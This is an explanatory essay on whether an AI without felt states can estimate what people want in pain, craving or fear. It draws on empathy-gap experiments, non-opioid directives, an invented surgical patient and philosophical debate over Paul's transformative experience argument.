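# Can an AI That Feels Nothing Estimate What People Want in Pain, Craving or Fear?

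## What does it mean to estimate a preference that depends on experience?

People often have to judge what somebody else wants. Nurses do it for patients, relatives do it for a parent who can no longer speak, and AI assistants now do it for their users. Usually this takes only ordinary facts about the person, but some wants depend on what it is like to be in pain, to crave a drug or to be afraid. Psychologists have found that calm people tend to misjudge these wants, even their own. Philosophers dispute whether anybody can know what a state is like without having been in it. Both problems apply to an AI that has never felt anything, because it has to answer people in pain without any memory of pain to draw on.

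Ana, an invented patient, is about to have a knee replaced. She tells her assistant that she wants no opioids after the operation because she fears dependence and dislikes feeling drugged. Two days after surgery, she is in severe pain. What does she want now, and what would she want if she were fully informed? The answer to the second question may differ both from what she said before the operation and from what she would say tonight.

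Some US states give Ana's request a legal form. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Voluntary Non-Opioid Directive* is a one-page form on which the signer refuses every opioid, even in an emergency when the signer cannot speak. Minnesota Statutes' *Nonopioid Directive*, from 2025, binds prescribers in a similar way, and the Minnesota House of Representatives' handout *What is a Non-Opioid Directive?* names ten other states with such laws. In Minnesota the patient can revoke the refusal at any time, in any way that communicates an intent to revoke it. So if Ana asks outright for morphine, the refusal lapses. If she is exhausted and says only "I can't do this", someone has to estimate whether she has communicated that intent.

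The wish to avoid opioids is common. In a trial of anaesthesia, *Patient preference for intraoperative opioid strategy and early postoperative recovery*, 49 of 177 patients chose in advance to have no opioids during the operation. That is easier to choose than going without them while awake. In a survey about knee and hip replacement, *Patient Perceptions Towards Reduction or Avoidance of Opioids*, 40% of respondents were willing to recover without any. Most patients still awaiting surgery were unsure, while those who had already had it were less often unsure and more often unwilling. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that anyone changed their mind. The difference could come from having felt the pain, or from having taken opioids and found that they worked.

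### The terms

A felt state is one that feels like something to be in, such as pain, craving, hunger or fear. A person experiencing a strong bodily or emotional drive is in a hot state, and a calm person is in a cold state. Ana was in a cold state when she gave her instruction, and she is in a hot state now as she lies in bed.

Much of the psychology of hot states goes back to Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996), an essay on why people act against what they see as their own interest. Loewenstein calls the drives behind hot states "visceral factors". They feel good or (usually) bad in themselves, and they change how desirable other things are relative to one another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and also makes food more attractive. Loewenstein distinguishes these drives from tastes, which change slowly and lastingly through experience and reflection. Visceral factors rise and fall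 quickly with circumstances and leave the person's lasting dispositions as they were. If Ana asks for morphine on the second night, nobody can tell from the request alone whether pain is temporarily overriding her unchanged view of opioids or she has learned something about post-surgical pain that she will still believe next month.

Experiential knowledge means knowing what a state is like from having been in it. The strict view, which Cath (2024) calls the "experience condition" in *Knowing What It Is Like*, is that a person knows what it is like to do or undergo something only if they have done or undergone it. Cath also describes an "answer condition", which requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?". The two conditions are consistent but in tension, because people can usually tell each other answers but cannot pass on experiences. To resolve this, Cath proposes that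 knowledge of what something is like comes in degrees, so a person can have some of it about experiences they never had. Ana may have lacked first-hand knowledge before her operation, and an assistant without feelings lacks it altogether.

An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the facts relevant to the choice. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, places informed preferences between actual preferences, which people have when they choose, and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Informed preferences require only accurate information and considered judgement about the options, and the amount of information required depends on the choice.

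This definition is hard to apply to Ana. Suppose her surgeon told her everything a surgeon can put into words. If what the pain will be like is also a relevant fact, she was still not fully informed before the operation. On the second night she knows what the pain is like, but it may have narrowed her attention so much that she can no longer think her decision through. Neither of her statements can simply be taken as her informed preference, so an assistant estimating that preference is estimating something nobody has observed.

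Some critics, Fumagalli reports, doubt that there is an informed preference to estimate. They object that people do not have an inner rational agent with tidy preferences, and that what a person would want under hypothetical conditions may reveal little about that person's good. Fumagalli replies that one can specify the conditions a preference must meet without assuming such an agent. One approach, from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, counts an option as clearly better for people only if they never choose the alternative when both are available. If their choices change with circumstances that have no bearing on welfare, the approach ranks neither option above the other, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. If being calm or in pain when choosing is such a circumstance, Ana may have no definite informed preference about opioids, and any confident estimate would be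 a mistake. That assumption is doubtful, though, because pain plainly affects her welfare. Either way, which of her preferences should count is partly an ethical question.

### Strength, choice and worth

The question "What does Ana want?" combines three things that an assistant might estimate: how strong her pain is, how the pain changes what she chooses, and how much she values relief. An assistant can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

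Patients in stronger pain are more likely to ask for relief, but some in severe pain do not. A systematic review of pain scales, *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients*, describes a study of abdominal surgery in which patients marked their pain on a 100-millimetre line. Of those who marked 30 millimetres or less, 4% asked for more pain relief, compared with 43% of those between 31 and 70 and 80% of those above 70. In another study in the review, patients said they would request an opioid at a median score of 8 out of 10, and 19% of those who scored between 5 and 10 wanted no more opioids. Many explained that the pain was tolerable. In *Pain score, desire for pain treatment and effect on pain satisfaction*, a study in an emergency department, only 146 of 334 patients wanted painkillers on arrival. Their average score was 7.0, against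 5.1 for those who did not want any. The score was the only factor that still predicted the wish for painkillers once the researchers took the others into account, but an assistant that knew it exactly would still often be wrong about who wanted them.

The gap between what people choose and what it is worth to them is harder to measure and probably matters more. Loewenstein holds that as a hot state intensifies, people will give up almost any amount of other goods for a little of whatever eases it. They also become more focused on the present, but only about that good. A hungry person becomes impatient about food but would probably choose between money now and money later just as a sated person would. An assistant can therefore make a fairly specific prediction about Ana, that she will care less about tomorrow's grogginess when she could have relief tonight. The prediction could be right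 without settling what relief is worth to her. Loewenstein cites Charlie T., a former heroin addict who, overwhelmed by craving, rushed out to find the drug while knowing that this was disastrous. Someone could have correctly predicted that Charlie would seek heroin without learning what it was worth to him by his own judgment.

Pain relief differs from heroin, and Loewenstein says it makes sense to take painkillers when in pain. On his account, people handle weak drives reasonably well, struggle to control themselves under moderate ones, and hardly make decisions at all under extreme ones. The gap between Ana's choices and what relief is worth to her should therefore depend on how bad her pain gets.

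Whether more pain relief is worth having also depends on its side effects, which a pain score leaves out. Aljohani, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Adults' experiences of perioperative opioid use*, surveyed 114 surgical patients at eight British sites by telephone within a fortnight of their operations. The median worst pain was 7 out of 10, but only 23 patients (20%) would have liked more treatment than they got. Two-thirds reported drowsiness and nearly half reported nausea, so more relief might have meant more side effects. Worst pain is only loosely comparable with the wish for more treatment, because 81% had already received opioids after surgery and the worst pain may have lasted only an hour. Among patients who took some part in decisions about their treatment, 15% wanted more of it, compared with 35% of those who took no part. The second group had only 29 people and the study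 cannot show cause, but the wish for relief may reflect how staff treated patients as well as how much pain they felt.

An assistant can also be right about what someone prefers without knowing how they feel. One that has known Ana for years might be right that she would rather be sore than sedated, and still have no idea how sore she is tonight.

### What an assistant without feelings can go on

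An AI that feels nothing has four kinds of evidence. One is later testimony, which is what people say once the state has passed. Examples are the telephone survey and the interviews that Aljohani and colleagues held three months after surgery, in which one man recalled with approval that staff had an opioid "standing by if I changed my mind". People may describe the state ("it came in waves") or say how good or bad it was ("I would have given anything to stop it"). The second kind, evaluative testimony, bears more directly on worth.

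Pooled testimony can mislead people who don't know which group they belong to, as is often the case with new experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher Moss's childbirth example. If half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, a pregnant woman might conclude that she has an even chance of finding it so. But if only 10% of mothers who decline an epidural call it miraculous, a woman who may decline one can no longer rely on that estimate. An assistant with ten thousand accounts of knee surgery would have the same problem with Ana, who may or may not resemble the patients who wrote them.

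Reports made in the moment are another kind of evidence. The simplest example is a bedside pain score. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people several times a day to report what they are feeling or doing. Such reports avoid the distortions of memory, but they can be hard for an unwell person to give. In one orthopaedic study in the review of pain scales, 56% of patients did not understand how to use the line scale. After heart surgery, patients aged 75 and over managed a scale made of words 81% of the time, the line 60% and a row of drawn faces 44%. Confusion and exhaustion were among the reasons for failure.

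Patients also show what they want through behaviour, such as asking for a dose, refusing one or no longer getting out of bed. One mother whom Aljohani and colleagues interviewed found her pain relief after a caesarean inadequate and arranged to get diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, on her own. That is strong evidence of what she wanted, and it doesn't rely on a rating scale. But behaviour can mislead observers about the feeling behind it. Loewenstein retells a case from the neuroscientist Pribram of a brain-surgery patient who said she was not hungry, then pushed other patients aside at lunch and stuffed food into her mouth. An observer would have inferred that she was very hungry, but when asked again, she still said she was not.

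The last kind is a calm person's forecast about a hot state. Ana's instruction and every signed directive are examples.

### Why assume that the assistant feels nothing?

We assume that the assistant has no felt states, which leaves open the separate dispute about whether existing models have anything like feelings. This assumption isolates the question of whether evidence about other people's states can serve the same purpose for the assistant that having been in such a state seems to serve for us.

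There is an old argument that an AI that feels nothing cannot estimate what people want in pain. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that when our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense what he suffers and can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in his place. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) takes that passage as its epigraph and turns it into a psychological model, in which people first predict how they themselves would react and then adjust for how the other person differs from them. When the researchers asked students about three hikers stranded without food, 79% mentioned having put themselves in the hikers' place.

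People mentally change places with others even where it makes little sense. Van Boven and colleagues had 139 undergraduates read about either Tom, who had testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died at birth. The students then rated how far they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women reading about Tom averaged +1.27, and men reading about Sheila averaged +0.98. When asked for similar experiences of their own, about half of the students listed one, including a serious flu and a professor's unfair grading. The ratings record what people believe they do, which may differ somewhat from what they actually do, but the habit looks robust.

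Ana's assistant cannot start from its own reaction, because it has none. If Smith was right, no amount of testimony will make up for this. But Van Boven and colleagues trace many of the errors people make about others to starting from their own reactions, since people underestimate how much a strong emotion would change them. An estimator that uses only evidence about Ana and patients like her loses whatever insight comes from imagining oneself in her bed, but it need not make that mistake. Whether this is better overall depends on how large the mistake is.

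## How well do calm people predict what they will want in pain or craving?

To find out how badly calm people misjudge a hot state, psychologists need a forecast and something to check it against. Ratings are easy to collect, but people have nothing at stake when they give them, so many experimenters have instead asked how much money someone would want to go without a cigarette or put a hand back into ice water. Most of the people they asked had been in the state before, some of them thousands of times, so their forecasts are a natural benchmark for an assistant that has never been in it.

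### Craving

Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) recruited 98 smokers for *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. All smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting (Cancer Research UK, *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*, 2008), so they had little reason to play down how much they wanted to smoke. One group went 12 hours without smoking before a first session, then held a lit cigarette without smoking it, which brought on a craving. A calm group smoked right up to the session. At the first session, both groups named the smallest payment they would accept to put off smoking for five minutes at a second session, when everyone would be craving. A comparison group came only to the second session.

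Once everyone was craving, the smokers could change their price. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?* reports that nearly half of those who had been calm now asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of those who had been craving all along. So calm smokers were more likely to underestimate their price, but many did not. Some people may have stuck to the figure they had already named, though, in which case the true gap between what calm smokers predicted and what they wanted while craving is larger.

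*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an eight-week study by Badger and colleagues (2007) of only 13 abstinent heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute opioid. The participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a regular dose, but at $60 just before one, when they were craving. The extra dose and the delivery date were the same, so the two values cannot both be good forecasts. Participants who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75, which suggests that $60 was the better forecast, though people also tend to value things less when they have to wait for them.

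Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate misjudged craving from other mistakes. Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, followed 397 American smokers for 12 weeks, paid them in some weeks for not smoking, and checked a random subset each week with saliva tests. The smokers overestimated their chance of not smoking in future by nearly 40 percentage points. Chaloupka and colleagues attribute much of this error to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes now, rather than to misjudged craving. They estimate that smokers gave later benefits about 67% of the weight they gave immediate ones, but expected to give them 85% in future.

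Projection bias, where people expect their future wants to stay close to their present ones, fitted these data less well. In the second month, some of the smokers got incentives to help them out of addiction, and their chance of abstaining afterwards rose. Beforehand, smokers had expected no effect, as they would if they were projecting their addicted state forward. Afterwards, they thought the programme had made things worse, which projection does not explain. A smoker who plans to abstain and fails may have forgotten how strong craving is, or may have remembered it well but overrated their own resolve. An assistant that corrected for the wrong mistake would still mispredict what the smoker will want.

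### Pain

Changes of mind like Ana's have also been documented in childbirth. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) found that women preferred to avoid anaesthesia when asked a month before labour and again in its early stages. As their discomfort increased, Van Boven and colleagues report, their preference shifted strongly towards having it. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) reports that the women had given birth before, so their earlier labours had not prepared them for what they would want, though some may have remembered labour well and hoped to manage without anaesthesia this time, or found this labour worse than the last.

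Read and Loewenstein's experiment controlled both the pain and who had felt it. They recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most held a hand in water at 2°C for 30 seconds while undoing and tightening a nut and bolt. A control group only saw the bucket and heard what the others had to do. Everyone then accepted or refused 15 offers, which paid $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in the water for one to nine minutes. They believed the experimenters would later draw one offer at random and hold them to their answer.

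People who had felt the water accepted 4.2 offers on average, and people who had only heard about it accepted 9.9. The two groups rated the intensity of the pain almost alike, at 2.8 and 3.1 on a seven-point scale, so the ratings alone would not have predicted this difference. The people who had never felt the water could describe it about as well as the others but were still far too willing to go in. When they came back a week later and the water was close at hand, they accepted 8.1 offers on average.

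Having felt the water helped less as time passed, at least for people who had been distracted from the cold. Read and Loewenstein had told part of their sample that the experiment was about manual dexterity, so that they would attend to the bolt instead of the cold. In this group, those who chose straight afterwards accepted 2.6 offers on average, while those who first chose a week later accepted 5.6. Among people who had attended to the cold, a week's delay made no reliable difference (4.7 offers at once and 3.9 later). Read and Loewenstein suggest that distracted people take in mainly the distress of pain, which nobody can relive afterwards, whereas attentive people store lasting information about the sensation. This explanation is tentative because the 82 participants were spread over five groups. Still, the experience helped even the distracted people who waited a week, who were much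 more cautious than people who had never felt the water.

Another ice-water experiment, by Nordgren and colleagues, tested whether people can judge afterwards how pain affected them. Participants took a memory test while in pain from the water, and the pain lowered their scores. Later the researchers asked how much it had affected them. Participants who were no longer in pain underestimated its effect, even though they had felt it themselves. Only those who were in ice water again as they answered judged it accurately.

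Pain can also alter plans for treatment that is still months away. In *Combine or Separate Future Pain?* (Andrade, Bianchini and Lucchiari, 2013), 62 patients at a Brazilian dental clinic who needed gum treatment on both sides of the mouth could have it all on one day or split it over two days a week apart. A dentist examined each patient twice, once with a mirror and once with a probe that measures the pockets between teeth and gums, and asked after each examination which schedule they preferred. Their pain averaged 0.3 out of 10 after the mirror and 4.1 after the probe. After the mirror, 72.6% chose a single day, compared with 54.8% after the probe.

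The order of the examinations also mattered. Patients who had the mirror first often switched to two days after the probe hurt them. Those who had the probe first did not reliably switch to a single day after the painless examination, so pain that has just ended may continue to affect choices. But there were only 31 patients in this second group, and the share choosing a single day rose from 54.8% to 64.5%, so Andrade and colleagues could have missed a real change. These results don't show that patients in pain chose badly. They had the treatment about six months later, and in the following week roughly four in five of those surveyed said they would choose the same schedule again.

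People also bid more to avoid an unpleasant food when they might really have to eat it. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, scanned the brains of 27 people as they bid between $0 and $4 to avoid eating foods such as pigs' feet and canned oysters. The first bids were imaginary. People then bid on the same foods for real, and anyone whose bid was too low for the food that the computer picked had to eat two or three spoonfuls. During the real choices, bids were higher and the scans showed distinct activity in the insula and amygdala, regions that the researchers associate with disgust and fear. This is what one would expect if imagined disgust has less force than real disgust. But the real bids always came second, so some of the rise may come from seeing the foods again.

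Imagined choices can also err in the opposite direction. Kang and Camerer cite work by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they actually gave up when the shocks were real. People can underestimate both how much they will dislike the unpleasant thing and how much they will dislike losing money. If they underestimate their dislike of losing money more, they will imagine paying more than they really would.

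### Predicting other people

A nurse or an assistant has to predict what somebody else will want. Van Boven and colleagues describe people doing this in two steps, starting from their own reaction. If that is right, a calm person's errors about themselves will also affect their predictions about others. The researchers tested this at a campus gym, where they asked people either just before or just after vigorous exercise to read about three hikers lost without food or water. Of those asked before exercising, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those asked afterwards. When people answered for themselves, the figures were 61% and 92%. Once the researchers took these answers into account, exercise no longer helped explain what people said about the hikers. But the same people answered both questions in one short survey, so some of the link may reflect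 a wish to be consistent, and nobody knows what the hikers would have felt.

Van Boven and colleagues offered some people $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and asked others in the same room to imagine the offer. Of the people who only imagined it, 31% thought they would accept, but 8% of those who really faced it did. The people imagining the offer also guessed that 36% of those facing it would dance. Most of that 28-point error began with their predictions about themselves, which were already 23 points too high.

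But knowing their own reaction reduced people's error in guessing about others by only five points. The people who really faced the dance nearly all refused, yet they guessed that 31% of the others would accept. People tend to believe that others mind embarrassment less than they do, and this belief was strongest among those who were feeling embarrassed at the time.

Nordgren and colleagues asked people to judge interrogation by cold, sleep deprivation or solitary confinement, some of them while they were themselves cold, tired or socially excluded. In each experiment, people who felt a little of the relevant discomfort were more likely to call the technique torture and to say that it should be forbidden. Van Boven and colleagues infer that policymakers, who judge in comfort, are too tolerant of such techniques. The experiments leave some doubt, since a shivering person might overrate how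 bad cold is, but even the shivering participants had felt only a mild version of what a prisoner would feel.

This habit can affect medical treatment. When relatives decide for a patient who cannot speak, they may ask what they would want in the patient's place, and so rely on a healthy person's forecast. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study by Bryce and colleagues, who asked people how much of their life they would give up for a better death, with less pain and more family support. The median answer was 21.6 months among people under 40 and zero among those over 40. The two groups differ in more than how close they are to dying, so the comparison does not isolate an empathy gap. Still, a 35-year-old son who reasoned from his own wishes could badly misjudge his mother's.

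### Does experience close the gap?

Most adults have often been hungry, sore and embarrassed, but Van Boven and colleagues conclude that such everyday experience does not remove the gap. Their main test of learning used a much milder state than pain, the reluctance to part with something one owns. In the basic version, owners of a coffee mug wrote down the lowest price they would take. Buying agents, who did not own a mug, had $10 to make one offer and could keep whatever money was left if it succeeded. Owners wanted $7.38 on average, and agents guessed $5.45. Only a quarter of the agents' offers succeeded, while an offer of $8 would have succeeded three times out of four.

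The researchers then let agents repeat the exercise four times, with prompt and clear feedback, and the offers rose. When the researchers switched to a different object of similar value, the offers were again far too low, so the agents had learned what to offer for one object but nothing general about owners. Being in the owners' position at the time helped more. Agents who had been given a mug to keep offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 for agents without one, and they earned more.

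Too much experience can even make people worse at predicting others' reactions. Participants who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than those who had copied it once, and expected it to be less funny to someone hearing it for the first time. Experience can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In a study by Hodges and colleagues, described by Van Boven and colleagues, new mothers and pregnant women who had never given birth tried to work out what other new mothers were thinking. The new mothers reported understanding them better but were no more accurate.

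Van Boven and colleagues suggest that having been in a state helps so little because people have little insight into how emotions affect them, even at the time. Emotions narrow attention, make some things feel closer, change how people interpret ambiguous events and push them towards particular actions. Afterwards a person can remember having been in pain, and perhaps what they did about it, but not how everything else came to seem unimportant. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) cites Loewenstein and colleagues, who compare the difficulty of imagining oneself in another bodily state to the difficulty of understanding another person.

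In the Social Science Space interview *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein made a stronger claim, that people do not seem to learn about these shifts however often they go through them. The experiments support a weaker one. More than half of the calm smokers did not raise their price, and people who had felt the ice water a week earlier were more cautious than those who never had. Much of the evidence also comes from experiments Loewenstein co-authored, on smokers, heroin users, ice water, dancing and mugs, and the ones on craving and pain had fewer than 100 participants each. Other researchers' dental and childbirth studies also found that people's preferences changed with the pain they were in. On balance, having felt a state gives people some guidance about it, but they cannot later judge reliably how strongly it will affect what they want.

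### Could a predictor without reactions of its own do better?

People rely less on their own thirst when they judge somebody they see as different. O'Brien and Ellsworth, whose work Van Boven and colleagues describe, gave people salty snacks with or without water and then asked them about hikers lost in the woods. When the hikers shared the participants' politics, 71% of the thirsty participants and 20% of the others thought that thirst would bother the hikers most. When the hikers had opposing politics, the figures were 37% and 25%. This is some evidence that it would help an assistant to have no thirst of its own to carry over to other people.

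That removes a bias without adding knowledge, and 37% might be much too low for people lost without water. Something else has to replace one's own reaction as the basis for the estimate. In a study of film preferences that Van Boven and colleagues cite, people who had been thinking about how a group differed from their own relied on stereotypes about what men and women like.

A record of what people did in the state would be a better substitute. Anyone who knew that 8% of earlier participants had agreed to dance would have predicted better than everyone in the room, embarrassed or calm, without ever having been embarrassed. A person could use such a record too, but would have to set aside their own reaction. This approach has a limit, because what the mug agents learned from one object didn't help them with the next. An assistant that learned only from calm people's forecasts instead would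 repeat their errors, even though it has no calm state of its own to project.

An assistant can't correct a calm person's forecast by assuming that every reaction will be stronger than predicted, because people also overestimate how intense their feelings about an event will be, an error psychologists call the impact bias. Van Boven and colleagues reconcile this with the empathy gap by distinguishing what researchers measure in each case. People underestimate how much a drive such as thirst or craving will change what they want and do, but they overestimate how bad they will feel about setbacks because they overlook how well they cope.

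So Ana's assistant has good reason to think she is more likely to ask for morphine than she expected when she refused opioids. It has much less reason to think her knee will hurt more than she expected, since the people who had only heard about the ice water were about right about how much it hurt.

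## Must you know what a state feels like to judge how much it matters to someone?

An assistant could use records of what earlier patients did to estimate how likely Ana is to ask for morphine. Estimating how much relief matters to her looks harder, because that seems to depend on what the pain is like, and the assistant has never felt any. The philosopher L. A. Paul is the best-known defender of the underlying idea, that people cannot put a value on a kind of experience they have never had. Paul was writing about people choosing for themselves, so the argument needs adjusting before it applies to an assistant judging for someone else.

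### Paul's argument

People deciding whether to have a child naturally think about what it would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that choosing on this basis is not rational, whatever they decide. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Paul objects that a childless person has no value to assign to parenthood.

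Paul illustrates this with Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about colour only from books and lectures. Until she leaves, she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that she doesn't know whether seeing red will fill her with joy or fear, and so can't know its value for her.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

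1. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, may lead to an experience of a kind the chooser has never had.
2. Someone who has never had an experience of that kind does not know what it would be like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience would be like cannot rationally judge its value for them.
4. Someone who cannot rationally judge the value of an outcome cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.
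5. So there are choices, including whether to have a child, that people cannot make rationally.

*Transformative Choice* (Paul 2015), a set of replies to critics, limits its conclusion to decisions that rest on what the chooser thinks the experience would be like. Even so, the argument applies to much more than parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary leaves her room and somebody asks her on a date. If there is any chance that the date will eventually lead to children, she must assign a value to parenthood before she can answer. Almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience, so if the argument works, it is a problem for nearly all of them.

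An assistant that feels nothing has never experienced any felt state, just as Mary has never seen red. If the third step holds for judgements about other people, the assistant cannot rationally judge what relief is worth to Ana, however much it has read.

Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, also called *Transformative Experience*, traces Paul's argument to three assumptions: people choose by consulting values that really exist in their minds, what an outcome would feel like matters to the choice, and the way to assess that feeling is to imagine the outcome. Critics have attacked all three. Many economists, for example, treat preferences as whatever a person's choices reveal, so they don't require people to consult a value before choosing. But Ana's pain plainly matters to her choice, so for her assistant the assumption to examine is the one about imagination, which Villiger thinks has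 probably drawn the most criticism.

### Estimating a value without knowing the feeling

Dougherty and colleagues accept that Mary cannot know in advance what seeing red is like, but they deny that this stops her from estimating its value. Mary may prefer sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt, so the same taste can be worth different amounts to different people. An experience's value is therefore separate from what it is like, and a person can have evidence about one without knowing the other. People can judge that a long labour or a year in solitary confinement is bad without having been through either.

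Dougherty and colleagues describe three ways to get such evidence, one of which is testimony. In their example, Mary reads a flyer for a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", where customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them said they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would clearly be rational for her to go in. Dougherty and colleagues say that they have never taken heroin or suffered extreme torture either, but that it would be rational for them to turn down a couple of dollars to be tortured.

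Testimony is usually more mixed than this. Suppose Mary reads that half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. She should think she is equally likely to like it or find it slightly nauseating. If liking it counts as +1 and nausea as −1, the expected value of trying it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so whether she should try it depends on her attitude to risk.

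People can also learn from behaviour whether an experience is good or bad. Dougherty and colleagues describe Sparky, a dog who runs along a beach, fetches a ball from the sea and chases a seagull, wagging his tail. Nobody knows what it is like to be Sparky, but anyone can see that he is enjoying himself. Similarly, Mary, who has never drunk alcohol, could tell from footage that a laughing, affectionate drunk was having a good time. If she saw someone with severe depression eating less, sleeping less and avoiding friends, she could tell that the experience was bad.

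The remaining method is to reason from similar experiences of one's own. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that nobody can know what Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, tastes like without tasting it. But Mary can read that it is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce, parmesan or anchovies. If such foods have always revolted her, she will probably dislike Vegemite. She could judge its value just from learning that everyone hates it, but to judge it from a description of its taste, she also has to consider what she has liked and disliked before.

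Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's argument seems convincing because it treats two kinds of ignorance as one. A person may not know what an experience is like, or may not know which of several experiences they will have, and either can occur without the other. People under a grey sky may not know whether they will walk home wet or dry, but they know what both are like. Conversely, if there were only one way it could feel to be a bat finding an insect by echolocation, people would know which experience the bat was having without knowing what it was like. When Paul says that Mary might feel joy or fear on seeing red, the problem is mainly that Mary doesn't know which she will feel, and decision theory is designed to handle that kind of uncertainty.

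To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 70% of patients like Ana who took morphine on the second night said the relief was well worth the side effects, and 30% said it was not. If we score the first verdict as +2, the second as −1, and going without morphine as 0, the expected value of morphine is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, which favours taking it. The percentages represent uncertainty about which experience Ana will have, and the scores come from what patients said, so the calculation doesn't require anyone to know what the pain is like.

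Kauppinen's *What's So Great About Experience?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different view of value. Kauppinen argues that an experience is good or bad in itself only because of its broadly hedonic quality, meaning how pleasant it is and how far it contributes to happiness. If so, nobody needs to know exactly what an experience is like to judge its value. Kauppinen would reject the example of Mary and the guard, because on this view someone who enjoys a taste and someone who dislikes it have different experiences. But Paul's third step still fails, because even if unpleasantness is part of what pain is like, a person can learn how unpleasant it is without learning the rest.

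### Paul's answers

Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed, in correspondence, that Mary could rationally rely on testimony in the simplest cases, those of the closet and the durian. But Paul replied that with many new experiences, people value the same outcome very differently. In a more realistic version of the durian case, a guidebook says that many people consider the fruit a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, a pen friend calls it the "king of fruits", and the prison guards are indifferent. Mary then has little idea whose reaction she will share.

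Dougherty and colleagues grant that such evidence may be too thin or too messy to support a precise estimate, but they deny that the novelty of the experience is the reason. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everybody is familiar with toothpaste. Some philosophers think that in such cases people should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

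Paul's reply is stronger when people are choosing for themselves than when they are judging someone else. Once Mary has tasted durian, she knows whether she likes it, and other people's disagreement no longer matters to her. But her own verdict is only one more opinion when she guesses whether her guard would like it. Likewise, a nurse who has had a knee replaced knows how much she minded the pain, but Ana may mind it much more or much less. Even patients who give similar pain ratings can differ over whether they want more opioids. Both the nurse and the assistant should therefore give a probability that Ana wants relief and be ready to find that she doesn't.

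Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, makes a larger concession, that expert advice can stand in for the chooser's own estimate of value. But Paul argues that a chooser needs more than this. A man blind from birth who is considering an operation to give him sight could learn from an expert that green will be his favourite colour, and still not know what seeing green is like. After the operation, he would also lose some of his skill at getting around without sight, and his relationships would change. Knowing what the new life is like would help him understand why those changes were worth bearing.

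Paul also holds that a person facing such a choice is deciding what kind of person to become, and that nobody else should decide that for them. This demand for authenticity does not apply to an assistant's estimate, because the assistant is not choosing its own future. It is a reason for the assistant to give Ana the estimate and leave the choice to her when she can make it, but not a reason to think the estimate is wrong. Villiger notes exceptions even for people choosing for themselves. Paul allows that a person can authentically refuse heroin on scientific evidence alone, and nobody has to imagine having a leg amputated without anaesthetic before refusing it. Very severe pain looks more like these cases than like parenthood.

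Paul also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that experiences can change what people care about, so those who have had one may be poor judges of whether others should want it. She observes that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that is no reason to have one. If an experience makes people value it, their testimony shows what they value now, but not whether they had reason to want it beforehand. Pain after an operation usually passes without changing most of a person's values, so this problem matters less for Ana's second night than it would for years of opioid dependence. But an assistant that counted satisfied people without considering why they were satisfied could make serious mistakes.

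Paul also denies that an experience's value can be separated from how it feels as easily as Dougherty and colleagues suppose. Paul argues that, given human psychology, people learn how to value an experience by having it. Until parents love a particular child, they cannot know how they will react to what they have to give up. The ice-water experiment seems to support this, but the people who had never felt the water had only a description to go on. If they had also heard how few offers the others accepted, they would have had evidence about how much the cold mattered, as Mary does about the closet. The experiment therefore shows how badly people value pain from a description, but it does not test how well they would do with other people's verdicts.

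### What testimony teaches about the feeling itself

People read books and watch videos to find out what experiences are like, not just how good or bad they were. This would be odd if Lewis and Paul were right that nobody can learn what an experience is like that way. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, gives the example of Karl Marlantes, who wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and politicians who might send them.

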